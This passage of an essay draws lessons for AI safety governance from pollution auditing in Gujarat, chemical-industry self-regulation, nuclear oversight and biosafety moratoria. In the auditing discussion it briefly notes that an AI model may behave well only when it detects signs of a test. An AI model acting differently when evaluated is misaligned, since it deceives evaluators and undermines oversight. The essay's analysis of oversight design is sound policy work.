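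The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants and could have their electricity cut off, so they had reason to fear accurate reports. Honest auditing would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on the reports.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, higher pay might achieve little without repeat visits, because plants could still bribe auditors. And if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the visits. A safety body that copied only one of the changes could therefore achieve less than it expected.

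Embedded evaluators face a similar conflict of interest when the AI developer they evaluate selects them and can decline to invite them back. Good evaluators may resist this pressure better than Gujarat's factory auditors did, but qualifications and codes of conduct did not protect the auditors' reports from it.

### Industry programmes without penalties

Labs could instead write their own safety rules and hold one another to them. The chemical industry tried this after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its main American trade association launched the programme, called Responsible Care, in 1989.

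Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

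King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured pollution using the toxic release reports that plants must file with the US government, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Firms in the industry's self-regulation programme polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same lines of business. They also improved no faster, and by some measures more slowly.

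King and Lenox had suspected that membership might act as a smokescreen. A company with a poor record could join, cite the codes when criticised, and make little effort, because outsiders could not easily tell it from a responsible member. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls these dangers *adverse selection*, where firms with poor records join, and *moral hazard*, where firms make less effort once they have joined.

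### How membership can mislead

Comparing members of an industry programme with non-members can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. If companies that were already going to cut pollution join for the good publicity, the programme may get credit for cuts it did not cause. A useful programme can also look useless if the companies that join are those that need help because they find it hard to cut pollution.

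Responsible Care shows how large the problem can be. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, which the association could have presented as a success. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives figures that look even better for the programme. From 1990 to 2000, average pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year among participants and 2.6% a year among non-participants. But participants differed from other firms to begin with, and dirtier firms tend to improve faster because they have more easy cuts to make.

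King and Lenox tried to remove such differences by looking at how each firm changed when it joined or left the programme. They found no statistically significant effect in either direction. However, few firms joined or left during those years, so there was little data for this test.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a better way to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which firms join. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also joins the programme, although the pressure in New Jersey gave that plant no direct reason to pollute less. Any improvement in Louisiana is therefore more likely to come from the programme. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from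 one Dow plant to another.

They applied this method to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that, on average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. Some of their estimates suggest that it raised the toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity of members' plants by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the average improvement. A small group of plants got cleaner because of the programme, but a much larger group got dirtier.

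The programme had no outside certification before 2002, so these results apply only to its weaker, earlier form. King and Lenox also suggest it may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. Those companies improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at their old pace. A club of AI labs might similarly put pressure on labs outside it but change its own members little.

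King and Lenox explain what Responsible Care lacked by contrasting it with the peer review run by American reactor operators, which a state regulator backed. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and gain nothing from protecting or harming it. A comparison of two industries is weak evidence for this, since the reactor operators were also fewer and competed less. The Gujarat trial makes the claim more credible, because outsiders with better information and a regulator with real penalties did reduce pollution there.

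Comparing industries that have safety codes with industries that don't would not show whether the codes work. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that they emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Such industries might have more accidents than others even if their codes prevented some. Similarly, AI labs that volunteer for a safety body might already be safer than other labs, so a good safety record among them would not prove that the body had made them safer.

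### From students and factories to AI labs

The students in these games could lose no more than the price of a few meals. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but AI developers also stand to gain far more by breaking an agreement. Labs compete to finish first, and the threshold games offered no prize for that. Low stakes are less of a problem in the studies of factories and chemical companies, where firms risked substantial sums and responded to penalties, or to the lack of them, much as economic theory predicts.

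The harm from AI is also much harder to measure. In Gujarat, an engineer could sample the same chimney as the auditor, typically within ten days, and show that a report was wrong. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a safety test and catch a made-up result, but not a flaw in the test. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as the trial did in its second year, might then reward them for making the same mistake as the second team.

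Factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters just for that day, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. An AI model may similarly behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Models are harder to surprise, because the test itself may contain those signs.

There are too few frontier labs for the kind of statistical study that exposed the failings of Responsible Care. But labs produce many models and evaluators write many reports, so a safety body could test the Gujarat reforms on a random half of the evaluations. For that half, it could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and have other teams repeat some of their tests. It could then compare the problems they reported with those reported by evaluators whom the labs had chosen. Such a trial could show whether independence makes evaluators more candid, but it could not measure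 the effect on extinction risk.

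## Nuclear oversight: from the Trinity test to reactor peer review

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb briefly thought their work might cause human extinction, a situation no experiment can recreate. Since then, governments have tried to control nuclear technology by treaty and inspection, and American reactor owners have set up a system for inspecting one another.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

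Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb. Bethe recalled that about eight physicists were working at Berkeley in 1942 when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough to start this reaction, the energy released might heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread until it destroyed all life.

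Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to a superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

Fusion adds energy to the hot air while electrons radiate energy away, so the reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists calculated both rates, and where they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic kind. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank in extremely hot air, but heating air that much would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning.

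Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin nevertheless ended their report by admitting that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Häggström treats this admission as what the physicists knew when they went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945, but the report dates from August 1946. According to Bethe, earlier calculations had settled the question before the test. Teller was a little less sure, and in October 1945 he wrote to a colleague that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

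In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.) Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) points out that Konopinski's analysis contains no probability and no way to derive one. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her account.

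If he did, his limit of three in a million was strict by current standards. The low end of Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. On this account, Compton thought that even a race against Hitler did not justify a substantial risk of extinction.

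The physicists and their superiors made the decision in secret. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that none of the scientists took their fears about nuclear weapons to Congress or the public. Some did object through official channels in 1945. A committee led by James Franck warned against using the bomb in the war, and more than 100 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard, but neither document reached President Truman. These protests were about bombing cities rather than igniting the air, but the same secrecy kept outsiders from checking Konopinski's work on the ignition risk.

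After the war, scientists discussed the danger more openly. Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" in a magazine article that examined the physics.

Kent describes a later case in which an outsider did find a mistake. In 1999 physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it could not. They also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk, and said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. The physicists withdrew the remark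 after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the assessment, and Kent knows of no attempt to seek approval again. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits well in advance and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment.

This advice is harder to follow for AI. Bethe could call ignition impossible because he relied on well-tested physics, which any competent outsider could have checked. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model will escape control, so they could not show that they had met a limit of three in a million. Outside reviewers are still useful, but they will disagree more often than nuclear physicists would have.

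The story also shows a danger of vetoes. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying for years. If the Trinity test had needed everyone's consent, someone in Compton's position could have blocked it simply because nobody had shown him the evidence.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, license peaceful nuclear work and inspect countries for secret weapons programmes. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the plan was to control the ore because nobody could make a bomb from knowledge alone. The committee wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear technology, since an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. An AI safety body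 that got all its expertise from the labs would have the same weakness.

Truman chose the elder statesman Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards. On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and according to a history by the US Department of Energy, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

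The Baruch Plan would probably have failed under any voting rule. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet leaders also believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, so they saw penalties without a veto as aimed at the Soviet Union.

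An AI developer or government that expects its rivals to outvote it has a similar reason to stay out of a safety body. Requiring consensus before a project can proceed would not reassure it, because any rival could then block its projects.

The Soviet documents also give reason to be cautious about general support for shared rules. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. Within weeks, Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control and approved a proposal for inspection bodies, while work on the bomb continued. The AI executives who ask for shared rules may be more sincere, but they will show it only by accepting terms that could stop their own work.

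### What nuclear inspectors can check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. It checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, but it owns no mines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes its methods, which include keeping accounts of declared material, visiting sites, installing cameras and taking samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), countries agreed on the agency's model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

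By June 2025 the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 countries, but they give inspectors very different powers. In June 2026, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna counted 140 countries that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. Countries with nuclear weapons have narrower arrangements, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

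| Countries | What the inspectors check |
|---|---|
| The 140 with a comprehensive agreement and the protocol | Declared material and signs of undeclared work |
| Those with a comprehensive agreement only | Mainly declared material |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Only items named in the agreement |
| China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Only selected facilities, from which the country may withdraw material |

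The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programmes are among those that accept the least inspection. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could inspect most of the world and still have little authority in the United States and China, where the leading labs are.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have found serious violations, including undeclared enrichment in Iran and false declarations by North Korea, but they cannot force a country to let them in. North Korea left the treaty that bans most countries from having nuclear weapons. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear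 watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026), and the agency can no longer verify what happened to it. Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Iran has a legal duty to accept inspections, but the IAEA depends on governments to enforce it, and they have not made Iran comply.

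AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and a second inspector can repeat the measurement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. AI chips and models are also easier to smuggle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that radiation detectors at borders cannot find AI chips, and that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them.

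One response is to count chips instead of inspecting software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews an argument by Baker that counting chips could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as the nuclear agreements that succeeded. This might well work for a limit on the size of training runs, since a country without enough chips could not exceed it. But inspectors could learn little about whether a model is safe by counting the chips it runs on. A limit on chips would also become outdated as developers learned to do more with fewer. The plan to control uranium mines had a similar problem, because by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be far more common than the planners had thought.

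### Reactor owners as hostages of one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In response, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. They all joined and gave it authority to put pressure on any of them. They did this because they recognised that one operator's actions affect them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

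INPO reviews each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the reviews as intrusive and say that the industry helps to write the standards but "INPO decides". Reviewers write up each serious weakness as an area for improvement. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO ranks the plants from best to worst once a year in a closed session with the companies' chief executives.

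INPO keeps its ratings private, which encourages staff to be candid with reviewers but prevents people who live near a plant from learning how it was rated. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so poor ratings cost operators money. If peer review and financial pressure fail, the NRC can shut a reactor down.

Pressure from other companies was not enough by itself at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. The NRC had the power to stop the plant, and INPO knew enough about how the company worked to hold its leaders responsible.

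In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees describes a surprising success for self-regulation. American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. This is weak evidence that INPO caused the improvement, however, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every American reactor operator had joined INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, as they could for a chemical industry programme.

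High output can also conflict with safety. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by the end of the year so its owner could look for cracks. The owner resisted, and the NRC let the plant run until February. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold back the high-pressure water inside.

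The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had influenced its decision. A second overseer adds less protection when both face the same pressure. INPO responded with new guidance, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) argued that the NRC had a similar problem, because many of its staff did not trust its managers.

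### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Reactor operators care about one another's safety because they share the consequences of accidents. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors, although their owners had done nothing wrong. Under American law, if an accident causes very large damages, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay.

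AI developers share only some of the blame for each other's failures. A disaster that killed thousands of people could turn the public against every lab. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a competitor, so a lab may profit from a rival's mistake. Extinction would affect all the labs equally, but they could not then put pressure on whoever had caused it.

Competition is an even bigger difference. When the reactor owners founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could teach one another to run plants more safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A reviewer from a rival lab would need to see unreleased models and training methods, which the rival would most like to copy. Independent evaluators would avoid this problem, though they may know less about how a lab works.

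INPO's reviewers also knew roughly what a well-run reactor looked like, and weaker plants could copy the best ones. Ranking AI labs would encourage the worst to catch up with the best, but even the best might not be safe enough.

AI developers resemble reactor operators in some ways. There are few of them, their leaders know one another, and several say they fear what a careless rival might do. But no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so a lab ranked last in a private ranking could ignore the result.

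The history of nuclear oversight gives more support to outside inspection, backed by a regulator's power to shut a project down, than to a rule that projects need consensus to proceed. It provides no precedent for such a rule. Commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide by majority vote, and members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations cannot veto one another's reactors. The best-known nuclear veto, in the Security Council, protected a country that wanted to go ahead.

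Governments could create some of the missing conditions by law. They could license frontier training runs and make every lab contribute to the damages when one causes a disaster. Each lab would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, at least for disasters the industry could survive and pay for.

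## Biosafety oversight: from Asilomar to mirror life

The nuclear record contains no rule that dangerous work must wait for consensus, but biologists have come closer to one. Three times, scientists have asked one another to stop experiments whose results might spread beyond the laboratory, and each time some of those asking had been doing or planning the work themselves.

### The 1974 moratorium

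In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues, found that some shared the worry, and postponed the experiment. His decision was close to what someone who could act alone would do under the principle of conformity.

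One person's restraint soon mattered less, because the technique became easy. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. When a scientist described the enzyme's uses at a conference in 1973, someone in the audience said scientists could now combine any DNA. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

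In July 1974 Berg's small committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses either to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or to DNA from other viruses. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before doing a third, much broader kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria.

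The moratorium carried no penalties, yet scientists observed it. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes some of the support the moratorium received. One company shipped its enzymes with a notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments. Scientists were probably also more willing to comply because the committee had proposed an international meeting for early 1975, so nobody was being asked to stop indefinitely.

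### How Asilomar reached agreement

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, 134 from research, government and industrial institutions and 21 from the news media. Berg decided the final list of invitations.

The organisers did not seek official government representatives. Public interest groups took no part, and according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, neither did anyone from China or the Global South. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. When Beckwith could not come and suggested a younger colleague from the group, the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists.

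David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that if the participants could not reach consensus, they had nobody else to turn to. At first they disagreed sharply. Some would not call any experiment hazardous, for fear of making the moratorium permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. A law professor added to the pressure by explaining that the scientists could be liable for any harm they caused.

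Two ideas made agreement possible. The first was to sort experiments by estimated risk and match the containment to it, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench for the lowest risks to airlocks and compulsory showers for the highest. The participants could then argue about where each experiment belonged instead of whether to allow them all. The second idea, proposed by the British biologist Sydney Brenner, was to breed bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

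The organisers were wary of holding votes they might lose, but Brenner forced them to. The participants voted on a draft statement section by section, by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable containment. They also agreed that scientists should not yet do certain experiments, even in the best facilities available.

Dissent came from both sides. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, had argued in a minority report that no recombinant DNA work should proceed without more data on the risks. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg objected to regulating risks that nobody could quantify, and feared that doing so would bring police into the laboratory. Less than a year earlier, Watson had attended the meeting that drew up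 the moratorium.

Asilomar produced rules because a large majority could outvote objections from both sides, though it is often remembered as a consensus. Lewis could have kept all this research on hold by himself if proceeding had required unanimity, and Watson or Lederberg could have blocked any restrictions if those had required it. The research later turned out to be much safer than many had feared, which nobody in the room could have known, so a veto for Lewis would have delayed useful work for little benefit.

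### Whom the guidelines bound

The NIH gave a national committee of scientists the job of turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Several members who favoured strict rules missed the 1975 meeting where the committee adopted its first full draft. Many people thought the draft was weaker than what scientists had agreed at Asilomar. Berg protested, as did 48 biologists in a joint letter. The committee tightened the draft that December, and the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

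The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. Its guidelines bound its own staff and the institutions it funded, which could lose their grants for violations. Companies that used only their own money could ignore them. The Food and Drug Administration later closed part of this gap by announcing that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

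In Britain, by contrast, the Health and Safety Commission could legally enforce the rules in industrial, government and university laboratories, and a national advisory group assessed the hazard of each experiment individually.

In the United States, the NIH had too few staff to check compliance and relied on committees at the universities and research centres themselves. These became today's *institutional biosafety committees*. Each must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. Under the current rules, an institution must register its committee and report significant accidents within 30 days, and the committee needs the NIH's approval before it lowers a project's containment level (NIH 2026). In August 2026 the NIH proposed to extend the system from recombinant DNA to most laboratory research with biohazards. Institutions would have to post their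 incident reports online, but a single committee member could approve some low-risk work.

A local committee can block a colleague's experiment, but the institution that hopes to benefit from the research appoints the committee. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that corrupted factory audits in Gujarat.

Scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not materialise, and the research had resumed without any known escapes. The NIH then relaxed the guidelines, moving many experiments into lower risk categories. AI developers might hope for similar treatment, but their evidence goes out of date faster. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1980 as in 1975, so each uneventful year was evidence about the next. A frontier developer's next model may be able to do things that its last one could not.

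### Did Asilomar keep the public out?

Critics say that scientists used Asilomar to protect themselves from public control. Their claim has some support: according to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, Baltimore told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

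The organisers also limited the discussion. In his opening remarks, Baltimore excluded biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should do this research at all. Twenty-five years later, many of the meeting's leaders gathered again and agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the questions, as one of the few non-scientists present in 1975 recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

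I think the criticism is right about the meeting but less fair to what came afterwards. Fredrickson believed that the NIH had to consult the public before issuing the guidelines. He revived an advisory committee of 20 people, only four of them scientists familiar with molecular biology, and invited groups such as Friends of the Earth to its meetings. From 1979, non-scientists made up a third of the 25 members of the national committee that reviewed the guidelines.

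Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. It appointed a review board of seven residents, a doctor and the city's health commissioner, and held extensive hearings. In 1977 it adopted an ordinance that required extra containment in new laboratories and health monitoring. This is a rare case of laypeople studying a technical danger and setting binding terms for the experts, though it is not the informed consent that a patient gives. A safety body for AI could include such a panel if the panel had similar time and access to witnesses.

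Scientists defeated stronger public control by lobbying against bills in Congress to regulate the research, none of which passed. The public therefore gained a say in how scientists did the research but hardly any in whether they did it. Britain's system shows that legal enforcement was a workable alternative, and most other western European governments came to use the British standards.

Some participants at Asilomar accepted restrictions because they expected legislators to impose worse ones otherwise, so the meeting is poor evidence of what scientists would do if no government were likely to act.

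### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve or to help develop vaccines. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

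In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that would help others repeat the experiments. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work and later extended it to about a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its position after reading revised versions of the papers. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

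A board that needed consensus to approve publication would have held back Fouchier's paper, and nobody can withdraw a method once other laboratories have read it. But the majority may have been right that the information would help countries watch for dangerous strains. The board could only advise, and it entered the dispute after the teams had made the viruses.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for such grants, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, because the funding agency decided which ones to send them.

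A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days, but officials took more than 14 months. About 40 projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 were still on hold, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese business site. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. When work must stop until officials write the rules, their delays can turn a pause into a long ban without a vote.

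The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include helping a pathogen spread, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce such an outcome, a new outside board reviews it and advises the funding agency. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

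Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A footnote in the policy directs reviewers to weigh medical benefits against possible harm but sets no standard for how much benefit would justify how much risk.

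The policy also relies on researchers to judge first whether their own proposals fall under the definition. If they think a proposal might, a committee at their institution helps them assess the risks before the outside board sees the project. Each year, the board may randomly audit up to 25% of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. A false declaration therefore has at least a 75% chance of not being audited, although the funding agency is also supposed to check every declaration.

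The policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research. Institutions that accept federal money must report any privately funded work of this kind, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. Banning private work would require a new law. The policy also can't bind other countries. It ends American funding for such research abroad and calls for a worldwide halt, but a foreign government with its own virologists can ignore that call.

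### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living cells consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one.

Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that antibiotics and human antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

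In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal.

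Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research on mirror life to restrict. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No government has yet passed a law against creating them, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

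Scientists agree much more about forbidding a mirror cell than about forbidding the steps towards it. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. Some biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, which could teach someone how to build a mirror one. Experts think a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away. Forbidding the early steps would mean losing valuable medical research, but if scientists forbid only the last step, a reckless group may find it easy to take.

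AI developers face a worse version of this difficulty. A mirror bacterium is recognisable enough to be named in a rule, but nobody can say which training run would produce the first model that could escape human control. Each model built along the way is also a product that people will pay for.

### What made restraint easier

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Making pathogens more dangerous | Mirror life |
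|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | Months of delay in a promising field | Possible loss of work on vaccines and outbreaks | Low for the organism, higher for the steps towards it |
| Commercial stakes | Small, though a few companies attended | Small, as governments fund most of it | None yet for the organism, some for mirror drugs |
| Number of actors | A small international field | Laboratories in many countries | No group known to be trying |
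| Agreement about the danger | It might be real, but its size was disputed | Deep and lasting division | Wide agreement about the organism |
| Outcome | A pause, then graded rules | Repeated pauses and changes of policy | A call not to build, and a US funding ban |

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. Commercial stakes were low in all of them, so none shows that scientists will hold back when their employers could lose a lot of money. The dispute over pathogens lasted longest even though little money was involved, which suggests that disagreement about the danger is enough to prevent a stable settlement.

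Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach could still work if a field is truly new, has no commercial interests yet and has few enough scientists for a moratorium to hold. Frontier AI meets only the last condition, and only if a moratorium needs to cover just the few leading labs. The leaders of these labs admit the danger, as the biologists did in 1974, but their labs already have investors and customers.

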